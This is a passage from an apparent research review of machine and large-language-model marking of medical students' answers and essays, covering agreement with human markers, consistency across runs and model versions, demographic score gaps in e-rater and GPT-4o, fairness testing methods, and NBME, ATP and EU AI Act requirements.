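Some of the disagreement may be due to the human marks. Based on the published variances, they appear to have had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, compared with about 2.1 for the model's marks. When nearly everybody gets a similar mark, even modest errors can reduce an intraclass correlation almost to zero. The expert may also have been lenient or inconsistent, but nobody can check this because each answer has only one human mark. Neither explanation would make it acceptable for a school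 to switch to marks that differ this much from the ones it now awards.

The Paris and Sydney results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o also did badly in Paris, so a school that had tested only that model would have rejected machine marking there too. The tasks also differed, because the Paris markers chose among three marks for a focused answer and had correct examples for comparison, while some of the Sydney questions required students to defend a treatment using the research evidence.

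### The same mark every time

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) studied consistency more thoroughly in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, they had four models score 122 summary statements that medical students had written about six virtual patients. Two experts had already agreed on scores for every statement. Two yes-or-no items in the rubric covered whether the facts were right and whether the statement identified the patient. Four other items, scored 0, 1 or 2, covered semantic qualifiers, the translation of findings into medical concepts, how far the statement narrowed down the diagnosis, and overall quality.

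Each model scored every statement five times under each of four prompts. All the prompts contained the rubric and the patient's case. Some added three scored examples, an instruction to think step by step, or both. The fullest prompt also explained the examples' scores. In the table, repeatability is Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement among the five runs, corrected for chance.

| Model | Repeatability, rubric only | Matches experts, rubric only | Repeatability, fullest prompt | Matches experts, fullest prompt |
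|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 59% | 0.99 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 58% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 76% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 48% | 0.52 | 60% |

With the rubric alone, Claude gave the same scores in all five runs, but 41% of them differed from the experts' scores. Mistral Large changed its scores much more often but matched the experts on 76%. A school choosing a marker by repeatability would have picked Claude, even though it matched the experts only slightly more often than GPT-4o did under that prompt.

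The study also reports intraclass correlations, all 0.88 or higher, but these are for the average of five runs. They overstate how consistent the scores would be in use if each student got feedback from a single run. For GPT-4o with the rubric alone, 0.92 for the average corresponds to about 0.70 for a single run, nearly the same as in Sydney.

All five runs took place within an hour or two, so the results can't show whether a model would give the same scores next term.

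Repeatability can also depend on the answer. Grévisse (2024), in *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro mark 2,288 answers from 12 courses at the University of Luxembourg, then repeated the marking on 373 answers where a model's mark had differed widely from the teacher's. Over ten gradings of the same answer, the standard deviation averaged 8% of the available marks for GPT-4 and 15% for Gemini. One student, asked for three causes of inflammation around the heart, had typed only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Gemini's marks for this answer ranged from zero to full marks.

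Gemini's marks varied this much on one other answer, a long list of symptoms of which only some were relevant. Most of the unstable marks were for questions that asked for a few items from a longer list of acceptable ones, and Gemini sometimes marked as if every item on the list were required. A sentence in the prompt saying that any three items are enough might have prevented this, and adding it would take the teacher almost no effort.

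### Rubrics and sample answers

Agreement with the expert differed across the four types of Sydney rubric. The table gives the average intraclass correlation, which is not affected by a constant difference in severity between markers.

| Type of rubric | What earned marks in the published example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Naming each of four ways to support breathing | 0.21 |
| Prescriptive | Correctness, structure and detail, on a scale from "not evident" to "excellent" | 0.09 |
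| Evaluative | Explaining how the evidence supports the chosen treatments | 0.07 |
| Analytic | Offering two rescue techniques that would work | 0.04 |

The order makes sense, since checking an answer for four named treatments takes less expertise than judging whether a rescue technique would help a particular patient. Jade and Yartsev suggest that experts may also reward good reasoning behind an incomplete answer, or accept several approaches where specialists disagree. A model can't follow these practices if they aren't in the rubric.

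But 0.21 is surprisingly low for a checklist, given that Burke and colleagues had found that even ChatGPT 3.5 rarely missed listed facts in student notes. Perhaps most of the Sydney students named all four treatments, so their scores varied too little to produce a high coefficient, or perhaps the expert gave credit for answers that didn't match the checklist. The ranking of the four rubric types is therefore more informative than the coefficients.

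At the Charité, too, the models generally agreed with the experts better on the yes-or-no items. Stadler and colleagues caution that the experts' scores were unevenly distributed, which may account for part of the difference. One exception was the smallest model, which did worst on what should be the easiest item, whether the statement identified the patient. At the University of North Carolina, Rajan, Alexander and Shenvi tested GPT-4o on 1,450 answers from case-based examinations (*Evaluating artificial intelligence vs. human grading*). Sidali and colleagues report that its grades in that test were comparable to the faculty's overall but differed more on harder questions and on those that asked students to understand or evaluate.

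Models tend to give higher scores when they mark without a rubric. In *Examining the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Marking Short-Answer Assessments*, Morjaria, Burns and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark 60 answers from McMaster University with a question-specific rubric, a general grading standard, both or neither. Scores were higher without the rubric, but their correlation with human scores was between 0.60 and 0.73 in all four conditions, with no significant difference. The rubric therefore lowered GPT-4's scores without clearly improving its ranking of the answers.

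Those correlations would probably be lower in an ordinary class. The researchers chose equal numbers of answers that people had scored 1, 3 and 5, whereas most McMaster students get a 3. Answers that differ widely in quality are easier to rank than answers that are mostly average.

The rubric's effect also depends on whether graded examples accompany it. *Automated assignment grading with large language models* (2025) found that models in a bioinformatics course graded more strictly when they had a rubric but no graded examples. *Evaluating large language models as graders of medical short answer questions* (Bolgova, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models experts' criteria did not consistently improve grading.

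A sample answer helps only if it is complete. Grévisse found more variable marks when the teacher's answer was short and left room for interpretation. GPT-4 also marked the teachers' sample answers, without being told who wrote them, and gave full marks to about three quarters. It tended to take marks off the very brief ones. A teacher might write "pericarditis, viral" as a reminder to a knowledgeable colleague, but a model may treat it as all a student needs to write, or as too brief for full marks.

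Including scored examples in the prompt can make a model's marking worse if the prompt doesn't explain the scores. At the Charité, adding three scored examples lowered Mistral Large's average agreement coefficient from 0.82 to 0.73. When the prompt also explained why each example had earned its scores, the coefficient rose to 0.85. Claude's coefficient rose from 0.63 to 0.70 with the examples alone, and to 0.77 with the explanations added.

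When the prompt had no examples, telling the models to think step by step had almost no effect on any of the larger ones. But the final prompts told the models to return only their scores, which left little room to write out any steps, so this result is weak evidence against step-by-step marking. The Spanish study of student records tested that method with the reasoning written out.

In Paris, the number of examples in the prompt was not clearly related to agreement. But with at most a dozen questions, only a correlation of about 0.6 or more would have been statistically significant, so a useful effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

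### Model, temperature and persona

The choice of model can matter more than anything the teacher writes in the prompt. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* (2026) compared two models on 2,358 answers by dental students, using the same 12-point rubric and no examples. The intraclass correlation with three trained experts was 0.87 for DeepSeek-3 and 0.64 for ChatGPT-4, compared with 0.84 among the experts themselves. Despite its excellent coefficient, DeepSeek-3 differed from the experts' score by more than one point on 38% of answers.

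In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied three settings separately. They used transcripts in which 21 German medical students questioned four fictional patients, a longer and less structured task than writing a short answer. Two people with medical expertise had rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The study compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0.2 or 0.7. Half of the prompts also told the model to act as a rater with medical expertise.

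Model size had the largest effect on agreement with the human raters. The smaller model's intraclass correlation with them was below 0.20 at every setting, while the larger model's was between 0.41 and 0.57. The correlation among the human raters was only 0.45, and with 21 students the true value could be anywhere from almost 0 to above 0.7. The study can show that the larger model was better than the smaller one, but not that it was as good as a human rater.

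The four versions of the small model agreed with each other at 0.60 to 0.81. A school that used several of them as a panel could mistake this agreement for evidence of accuracy, even though their scores would mostly duplicate one another. Agreement could also mislead on a single criterion. All the models, large and small, tended to agree with each other, but not with the human raters, on whether a student's questions suggested particular causes for the symptoms. The models' scores probably reflected a different interpretation of the criterion from the raters', and rewording it would be a simpler remedy than adding more models.

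The human raters' average score was 3.19. With the plain prompt and low temperature, the small model averaged 3.52 and the large one 3.29. Raising the temperature added about a quarter of a point to the small model's scores and almost nothing to the large model's. Telling the models they were experts also raised scores, by about 0.27 for the small model and 0.13 for the large one, and Jung and colleagues found that this moved the scores further from the human ratings.

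Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical marks either. In Berlin, GPT-4o's repeatability at temperature zero was only 0.59 with the plainest prompt, but 0.92 or more with better prompts.

These studies do not support a general correction for severity. GPT-4 models were too harsh in Sydney and too generous at McMaster when they had no rubric. In Luxembourg, GPT-4's average was only three percentage points below the teachers', but this was because errors in both directions partly offset each other. It often withheld full marks from answers that teachers considered perfect, and it gave a median of a third of the available marks to answers they considered worthless.

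### The human standard

In the Paris study, three physicians marked the answers and agreed closely, and the Charité study used a score agreed by two experts. The Sydney and Luxembourg studies had only one marker per answer, the same weakness as in Thomas and colleagues' study of student notes.

More markers also help identify bad questions. In Paris, four of the five questions on which the physicians agreed least were also among the worst for Claude and o3. These questions didn't have the most varied answers or need the longest ones. Sidali and colleagues suspect that the questions were imprecise and the marking guidance incomplete. If they are right, a better model won't solve the problem, because there is no settled mark for it to reproduce. Before trying a machine, a school could have two people mark 30 answers to each question and rewrite the guidance wherever they disagree.

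The machine must also mark without seeing the human mark. When Grévisse included the teacher's grade in GPT-4's prompt, 98% of the answers that GPT-4 gave full marks had also received full marks from the teacher, compared with 91% when GPT-4 marked without seeing the grade. The extra agreement is not evidence of how well GPT-4 judges answers itself. A school that uses a model as a second marker but shows it the first mark loses most of the benefit of a second opinion.

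### A new version is a new marker

In the Paris study, agreement with the physicians varied between versions of OpenAI's models. It rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and again to o3, then fell with GPT-5, the newest. A school that had approved o3 and then switched to GPT-5 because it was the better model in general would have got a worse marker for these questions.

The most recent models in these studies date from around September 2025, and newer, much stronger ones are now in use. But a stronger model may not be as strict as the one it replaces, and a small difference in strictness is enough to change who passes.

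A school can't tell whether the model has changed unless it knows which version it used before. Stadler and colleagues give the exact dated version of each commercial model. Jade and Yartsev call theirs ChatGPT 4o but give its technical name as "gpt-4-turbo", which is a different model, so it is unclear which one produced the Sydney marks. With every set of marks, a school should record the dated version, the temperature, the full prompt and the number of answers per prompt. Where the vendor allows it, the school can also fix the version for the length of an examination, but this only postpones the change because vendors eventually withdraw old versions.

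The practical way to monitor a marker is to keep a fixed set of answers with settled human marks and rerun the system on them whenever something changes. The set should include many answers near the pass mark and some odd ones, such as blank lists, denials and correct answers in unusual words. Nobody should use these answers as examples in a prompt or to improve its wording, since the system would then mark them more accurately than other answers.

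If the set has 200 answers marked out of 10, and the differences between the old and new versions' marks have a standard deviation of 1, the school can estimate the average change in severity to within about 0.14 marks. If it instead used 200 fresh answers for each version, and marks had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin would be about 0.29 marks, because differences between the two groups of students would add to the uncertainty.

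In the earlier example with a pass mark of 5, the 2012 framework's limit of 0.15 standard deviations equals about 0.22 marks. A new version that was harsher by that amount would raise the failure rate from 16% to about 20%. The fixed set is precise enough to detect such a change, but the fresh samples may not be.

Before comparing an updated version with the old one, the school should run the old version several times. o3's QWK can go from 0.82 to 0.89 with nothing changed, so a difference of 0.05 after an update may be noise. The school should also count the answers whose marks crossed the pass boundary in each direction, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A physician can then reread those answers without knowing which version gave which mark.

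A fixed set of answers only covers the questions in it. It can show that a model has become stricter in general, but not that the sample answer to this year's new question is too short. People still need to mark some answers to each new question, and the school has to take these answers from its current students, whose wording may differ from that of the students who wrote the fixed set.

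## Essay scores and differences between groups of writers

A school can use a fixed set of answers to check whether a new version of a scoring program is stricter on average, but it needs to know who wrote the answers to check whether the program is stricter with some students than with others. Much of the research on such differences concerns general essay tests, particularly e-rater, which ETS has used to score essays in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) since 2008.

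### What e-rater measures

E-rater predicts human scores from features of the text. A chapter by Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey in Yaneva and von Davier's book lists the ten features of the 2006 version. Four are the rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style. Two describe organization and development, and two describe the sophistication and average length of the words. The last two compare the essay with others at each score level. A linear regression fitted to human scores gives each feature a weight, and the essay's score is the sum of the weighted features.

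GRE test-takers wrote two essays, one giving their view on an issue and one evaluating an argument, each scored from 1 to 6. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that ETS's automated scoring did almost as well with one set of weights for all topics as with separate weights for each. On issue essays, scores from the shared weights correlated with a human rater's at 0.79, compared with 0.74 between two human raters, even though they left out two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic. Adding those features and fitting each topic separately raised the correlation only to 0.80.

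The researchers concluded that content had mattered little to the human raters. Vocabulary may instead be a poor measure of content, in which case the comparison can't show how much content mattered to them. Either way, a scorer that works this well without assessing content is unsuitable for diagnostic essays.

### Gaps by country and ethnic group

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater's scores with human scores for different groups of GRE test-takers. For most groups the averages were nearly the same. The largest gap was for test-takers from mainland China, whose issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. E-rater also scored their argument essays higher than human raters did, but by a smaller margin. African American writers got slightly lower scores from e-rater than from human raters on argument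 essays, about 3.1 compared with 3.3. Johnson and McCaffrey report that the study also found relatively low machine scores for speakers of Arabic and Hindi. On the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), e-rater gave students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong scores that were too high, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site.

Mainland China and Taiwan share a language, but on the GRE only the mainland had a large gap, so the researchers suspected coaching. Some schools on the mainland encourage students to memorise long, correct passages general enough to fit almost any topic. Human raters had instructions to mark such passages down, but e-rater couldn't recognise them. The smaller gap on argument essays fits this explanation, since general text is harder to use in a critique of a particular argument. The TOEFL result for Taiwan fits it less well, unless students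 there prepared differently for the two tests.

Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, used essays from 2009 and 2010 to look for causes of these differences. These are some of their results for issue essays, as given in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection. A positive gap means e-rater scored essays higher than the human raters did.

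| Group | Essays | Human mean | e-rater mean | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

The Chinese essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but e-rater scored them above average for organization and vocabulary. Expert raters reread the essays where the scores from e-rater and the first rater differed most. Ramineni and colleagues concluded that e-rater penalized grammatical errors too little, overvalued long essays and occasionally undervalued content.

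Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, write that human raters seem to use conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might decide, for example, that an essay without a real argument can't get more than a 3, however well it is written. In a weighted sum, long paragraphs and unusual words can make up for the missing argument. Any writer can benefit from this, but a whole group will benefit if its schools teach students to write that way.

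### Errors that cancel in the average

A small overall difference between machine and human scores can hide large differences for particular groups. In an ETS evaluation of more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, the average difference between e-rater and human scores was 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. However, it reached 0.60 for issue essays from China and −0.18 for argument essays by African American writers. Both differences exceed in size the 0.10 that the 2012 framework allows for a subgroup.

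The small overall difference between machine and human scores results partly from how the model is fitted. When a least-squares regression includes a constant, its errors on the training set always average zero, so if its scores there are too high on average for one group, they must be too low for others. In an invented example, 100 students in each of two groups write an essay. The human scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 60. The machine scores everyone in group A three points higher than the human rater did, and everyone in group B three points lower.

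| | Human mean | Machine mean | Fail by human scores | Fail by machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 73 | 16 | 10 |
| Group B | 70 | 67 | 16 | 24 |
| Everyone | 70 | 70 | 32 | 34 |

Students in group B now fail about two and a half times as often as equally good students in group A, even though the overall means are equal, the correlation is 0.96 and the number of fails hardly changes. Harm to a small group is even harder to notice. If group B made up 5% of the class and each of its students lost five points, the other students would need to gain only about a quarter of a point each to keep the overall mean the same.

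Because of the gaps it found, ETS used e-rater in the GRE only as a check. If the e-rater score was within half a point of the human rater's, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the writer got the average of the two human scores. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need that second reading, so it gave up much of the possible saving, but no machine score counted toward anyone's result. INCITE's developers, by contrast, intended to pass the strongest examinees on its scores alone.

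### Length and surface features

English teachers and writing specialists also object to machine scoring for reasons other than the gaps between groups. An annotated bibliography from NCTE, the US National Council of Teachers of English, cites the argument that machine scoring may teach students to value surface features of language over content. Les Perelman of MIT, quoted in *A few more e-rater notes* on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, takes the gap for Chinese writers as evidence that coaching and gaming work on e-rater. The blog describes how a teacher might have students memorize an opening sentence about improving physical health, with a blank for the topic, and use it for almost any question.

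E-rater can reward length without counting words. It measures organization by the number of discourse elements (such as a main point or a conclusion) in an essay, and development by their average length. Multiplying these two measures gives roughly the length of the essay, so a student who writes more will raise at least one of them.

ETS tested an early version of e-rater for weaknesses by inviting writing experts and others to trick it. They wrote 63 essays. Of the 30 they expected e-rater to score too high, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than from the human readers. Repeating the same paragraphs several times was among the most effective tricks. Attempts to get an undeservedly low score worked for only 10 of 24 essays. Across all 63 essays, e-rater's scores correlated at about 0.4 with each human reader's scores, compared with 0.82 between the readers.

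The developers responded by adding filters to later versions, which Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report flag this kind of repetition and send the essays to human raters. In the 2006–2007 data, a set of such flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had scored zero. These were probably the easiest cases, because a zero means the essay doesn't respond to the question at all. A memorised passage on roughly the right topic is much harder to catch.

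They could also answer that long essays are often better. Among GRE essays of 800 to 1,000 words, which exceeded e-rater's original limit, 35% of issue essays and 74% of argument essays got the top score. That is a fair defence if the extra words added reasoning, but length can impress human raters too.

Bridgeman (2012) gives a stronger reply in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, which challenges the belief that a machine can't predict how people will score someone's later essay if it can't judge thinking. ETS had tested this on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice, by using scores from one sitting to predict the human score from the other.

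| Scores used for the prediction | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human rater per essay | 72.9% |
| Two human raters per essay | 76.6% |
| One human rater and e-rater | 77.7% |

E-rater clearly added information to a single human score, about as much as a second rater did. But the percentages are averages over all writers, so they don't show whether this holds for a particular group. The scores were also used to predict only results within the GRE. In an older ETS study, trained raters scored samples of students' coursework, and those scores correlated at 0.31 with one rater's GRE essay scores, 0.24 with e-rater's and 0.33 with the two combined. That version of e-rater was a weaker measure of writing outside the test than the human rater, but combining the two improved the correlation slightly.

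The best-known claim that machines score as well as people came from a 2012 trial of nine vendors' systems on school essays. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that the trial compared human raters with each other but compared machines with the final score. In four of the eight sets of essays, the final score was the higher of the two human scores. The comparison is seriously flawed because a machine trained on those final scores could learn to round up, while the human raters had no reason to.

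Perelman also points out that half of the sets tested understanding of a text, and that a program counting key phrases could score some of them well without assessing writing. This is less of an objection in medicine, because when examiners read a patient note for its findings, counting those findings measures part of the construct.

### Tests for fairness

Comparing average machine and human scores within each group, the obvious test for bias, can flag a fair machine scorer as biased. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) discusses alternatives, and a chapter by Johnson and McCaffrey explains the methods with a worked example.

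The problem is that a regression's predictions are less spread out than the true scores (the averages over all possible raters). Strong groups therefore tend to get machine scores that are too low, and weak groups scores that are too high:

expected gap = (share of true-score variance explained − 1) × (group's true average − overall average)

If the machine explains 70% of the variance and a group's true average is half a standard deviation below the overall average, the expected gap between the group's machine and human scores is (0.7 − 1) × (−0.5), or +0.15 standard deviations. This is over the subgroup limit, even though the machine may score equally good answers the same way whichever group wrote them. Stretching the machine's scores to the same spread as the human scores reduces the gap.

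Johnson and McCaffrey therefore prefer to compare people of equal ability:

machine score = constant + (slope × true score) + group difference + random error

The scorer is fair in this sense if the group difference is zero for every group. A stricter definition also requires the slope and the amount of random error to be the same across groups. Neither definition requires groups to have equal average scores, since their abilities may differ.

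Nobody can observe a true score, and using one rater's score instead distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups' true averages differ by 10 points and a single rater's reliability within each group is 0.7. A machine that reproduced every true score would then appear to give the stronger group three points too many, because the rater's random error hides 30% of the real difference. Johnson and McCaffrey correct for this with errors-in-variables regression, which needs a subset of answers with two human scores to estimate the rater error and remove its effect.

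The methods were tried on three reading questions for middle school students, with 16,200 to 18,500 answers each. The scorer used only the pairs of letters in each answer. One of the two tests found statistically significant group differences on all three questions, but they were tiny on two. On the third, which had a four-point scale, Asian students gained about 0.22 points relative to American Indian and Alaska Native students whose answers were equally good.

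Four of the five letter pairs that contributed most to this gap came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive", which Asian students had repeated more often. Their answers also contained more different letter pairs (127 on average, against 82), and this alone accounted for about 0.07 points of the gap. In effect, the scorer gave higher scores for copying and length. Refitting it with a penalty for group differences removed much of the gap and lowered its PRMSE from 0.62 to 0.60. Accuracy was so poor either way that Johnson and McCaffrey suggest not using a machine for that question.

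Both tests assume that the human scores are fair, which is a large assumption for clinical notes because grammatical mistakes can sway physicians. If physicians take three points off notes in clumsy English and the machine learns to do the same, neither test will show a bias. If the machine ignores grammar, both tests will make it look too generous to second-language writers, even though the bias is in the physicians' scores. A school could test its physicians directly by writing two versions of several notes, one in fluent English and one in clumsy English with the same findings, and giving the versions to different raters.

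### Language models as essay scorers

The gaps between e-rater and human scores for different groups don't predict the gaps for a language model. The Hechinger Report describes an unpublished ETS analysis from 2024 in which GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. It gave an average score of 2.8 on a six-point scale, while human raters gave 3.7. GPT-4o's scores were about 0.9 points lower than human scores for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students, whom some older scoring programs had scored higher than human raters did.

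The ETS researchers don't know why GPT-4o marked Asian American students down the most. The Hechinger Report suggests the cause may be linked to high achievement, since these students had the highest scores from human raters. GPT-4o gave the top score of 6 to only three essays, while human raters gave it to 732. A scorer that rarely gives top scores lowers the average most for the group with the largest share of top essays. Comparing GPT-4o's scores for equally good essays from different groups could separate this effect from bias against Asian American students. GPT-4o might also have been less severe if it had been given scored examples.

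Huang and Wilson (2025) compared newer language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with an older feature-based scorer on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. Both kinds of scorer produced disparities for English learners, but the older scorer's were larger.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest test of differences in machine scores by first language. Google's open model Gemma 3, tuned on 480 essays, scored 12,100 TOEFL essays on other topics, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The human scores were available only as low, medium or high, and the model's agreement with them was just above the usual threshold, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.702. Within each of the three human score bands, speakers of European languages got higher machine scores than speakers of East Asian languages.

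Comparing writers within a band is a rough version of the equal-ability test, and may be too rough here. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the German speakers' medium essays were about a quarter of a point better on average than the Japanese speakers'. A fair scorer would then also have given them higher scores. Comparing essays that received the same original human score would show how much of Gayed's gap remains, but the public data leave those scores out.

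The makeup of the training data can also affect bias. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* (2025) found no bias in scorers of science answers when the training set included about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, but possible problems with about 200. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li) found that adding essays written by a language model for under-represented groups can reduce bias. When a medical scorer is tuned on a few dozen notes per case, only two or three of them may be by second-language writers.

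### Medical writers

Second-language writers, who include many international graduates, could lose points if a scorer rewards fluency, as the Southern Illinois essay scorer may have done. They could also lose points for describing a symptom in words that do not appear in the training set. International graduates may have learned to write notes in a different format, with different abbreviations and drug names. A scorer whose vocabulary came from US notes could miss findings in their notes that a physician would recognise.

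Phrase matching may penalize students with dyslexia for their spelling. INCITE tolerates small misspellings, but "newmonia" is two edits away from "pneumonia", which gives a similarity ratio of 0.88. The ratio between "contusion" and "concussion" is slightly higher, at 0.89. A threshold strict enough to keep those two diagnoses apart would therefore also reject "newmonia", unless someone had added it to the dictionary. Language models should handle such spellings much better, but they could still give a badly spelled note a lower score for overall quality.

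Very little medical evidence has been published on these groups. The main results for ACTA, the note grader at UT Southwestern and the New York hospital scorers are averages over all writers. In Latifi's figures from the Canadian licensing examination, machine scoring credited wrong answers more than twice as often in French as in English. Each language version of the examination had its own model, so the comparison doesn't show how a single model would score people who write in their second language.

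For INCITE, Runyon and colleagues state that they "empirically confirmed" that the software did not bias scores by any demographic characteristic. They don't report the groups, the number of examinees, the size of any differences or the method. They had also expected no bias, because the physicians whose scores trained the software saw notes without identifying details, and because people had chosen all the features. Both precautions help, but a note without a name can still show that its writer learned English late. The quality of the features also depended on the dictionaries, which came from a small number of notes per case. With more than 25,000 examinees a year, the developers probably had enough data for a convincing test, so publishing the figures would have taken little extra work.

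A single school usually doesn't have enough data to measure the gap between machine and physician scores for a small group of students. If machine and physician totals correlate at 0.90 and have the same spread, the standard deviation of the difference between them is about 0.45 times that of the scores. With ten dyslexic students in a class, the margin of error for their average gap is about 0.3 score standard deviations, three times the subgroup limit, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the gap is within the limit. Reducing the margin to 0.05 requires about 300 such students. Even the six University of Texas schools that plan to share a grader would need five years to reach that number if each had ten a year.

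National examinations can collect the data for group comparisons much faster. Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, used a nationwide US sample to compare human and machine scores for students with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A medical licensing body could make the same comparison on patient notes if it recorded which examinees had a disability and had two physicians score some of the notes.

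## What examination bodies and the law require

In August 2026 the NBME published its general position on using AI in its examinations. Its *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* covers the subject under the heading "Technology assists, humans decide." Victoria Yaneva, the NBME's director of data science, explains there that people and AI can both introduce errors and bias, but AI can't be accountable for them because it "lacks agency and intent."

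For this reason, a person would need to answer for the marks even if the scorer never made a mistake. But people can answer for a mark without having read the note. Under the plan for INCITE, physicians chose the findings that earned credit, but no physician would have read the notes of the examinees the software passed. The NBME doesn't specify whether "humans decide" means a design like this or one in which a physician reads every note.

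The NBME also wants research, validation and monitoring before a system goes into operation, partly because examinees could exploit a weak one. The University of Texas schools plan to deploy their shared grader first and run the cross-institutional studies afterward. The NBME doesn't specify a minimum level of agreement with physicians or a limit on differences between groups, so outsiders can't tell when it would consider a system ready.

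The report neither names nor rules out an NBME or USMLE score that currently depends on machine scoring of free text, but the published history suggests there is none. Patient notes were dropped along with Step 2 Clinical Skills before INCITE went into use, and the short answers in the medicine examination didn't count toward scores. Software does score the Step 3 case simulations, but it uses the orders examinees place for the patient rather than their prose.

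### Guidance from the testing profession

The 2014 *Standards* recommend that developers who use an algorithm to score complex answers document what answers at each score level look like, along with the theory and data that justify the algorithm. The commentary calls for evidence before live use, such as agreement with human raters and a check for bias against subgroups. If full details would help people coach for the test, developers may describe the algorithm in general terms and have independent experts review it in confidence. This edition predates prompted language models, whose workings are much harder to document.

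The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) is the testing industry's trade body. When it issued its *Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2022), it noted that there were almost no final laws or regulations on the subject. It has since published several guides, including one on human oversight. Kimberly Swygert of the NBME co-chairs the ATP subcommittee on responsible AI use and brings its guidance back to the NBME, so the two organisations' views are not independent.

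The ATP's most detailed advice is in its joint guidelines with the International Test Commission (ITC). Version 1.1 dates from July 2025, according to *Making sense of the updated technology based assessment guidelines* (Huseyn, 2026). The ITC and ATP describe the guidelines as promoting good practice, not as mandatory. In the seven guidelines on automated scoring, they recommend statistical evaluation, well-scored training answers, a stated reason for automating, a way to detect unusual answers, and a procedure for handling errors.

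One of them calls for "bias-free" methods that internal and external experts can explain and evaluate. No current language model could meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because experts can't fully explain how such a model arrives at a mark, and a single school usually has too little data to rule out bias.

The guidelines also list five ways to combine people and software, which Joanna Williamson reproduces. They range from fully human marking to fully automated marking with no human review. The guidelines don't forbid full automation, but the choice should suit the stakes and depend on how well each method performs.

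### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice law. It classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk at every level of education, so software that grades medical students' notes or essays would normally qualify. Calling the marks formative doesn't exempt the software, because the category includes systems whose results are used only to guide a student's learning.

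The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it, as the law firm Orrick explains in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most of the duties fall on the provider:

- **Data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Documentation.** The provider must write technical documentation and instructions for use, and the system must keep a log of its operation.
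- **Human oversight.** The design must allow people to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.
- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level, which the provider has to declare. The Act contains no figure.

A medical school that deploys the system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. It also has to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

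A school can also become a provider, because the Act treats anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose as its provider. If the schools in Paris, Berlin and Luxembourg used their prompts to grade students, each would probably have both sets of duties. They would need test answers that represented their own students, even though they had not trained a model.

Some uses in education are exempt from the Act's high-risk duties because they don't materially influence a decision. One example in the preamble is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from an established grading pattern. Software that looks for inconsistencies in finished human marks may therefore be exempt, but software that gives the first mark is unlikely to be.

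None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in education, to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which are generally subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly. Schools that adopt a grader before the deadline will want to know whether a new version of its language model counts as such a change.

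Orrick reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Schools may need this, because they can't check whether a grader marks down students with dyslexia unless they know which students have it.

### England's rule against AI as sole marker

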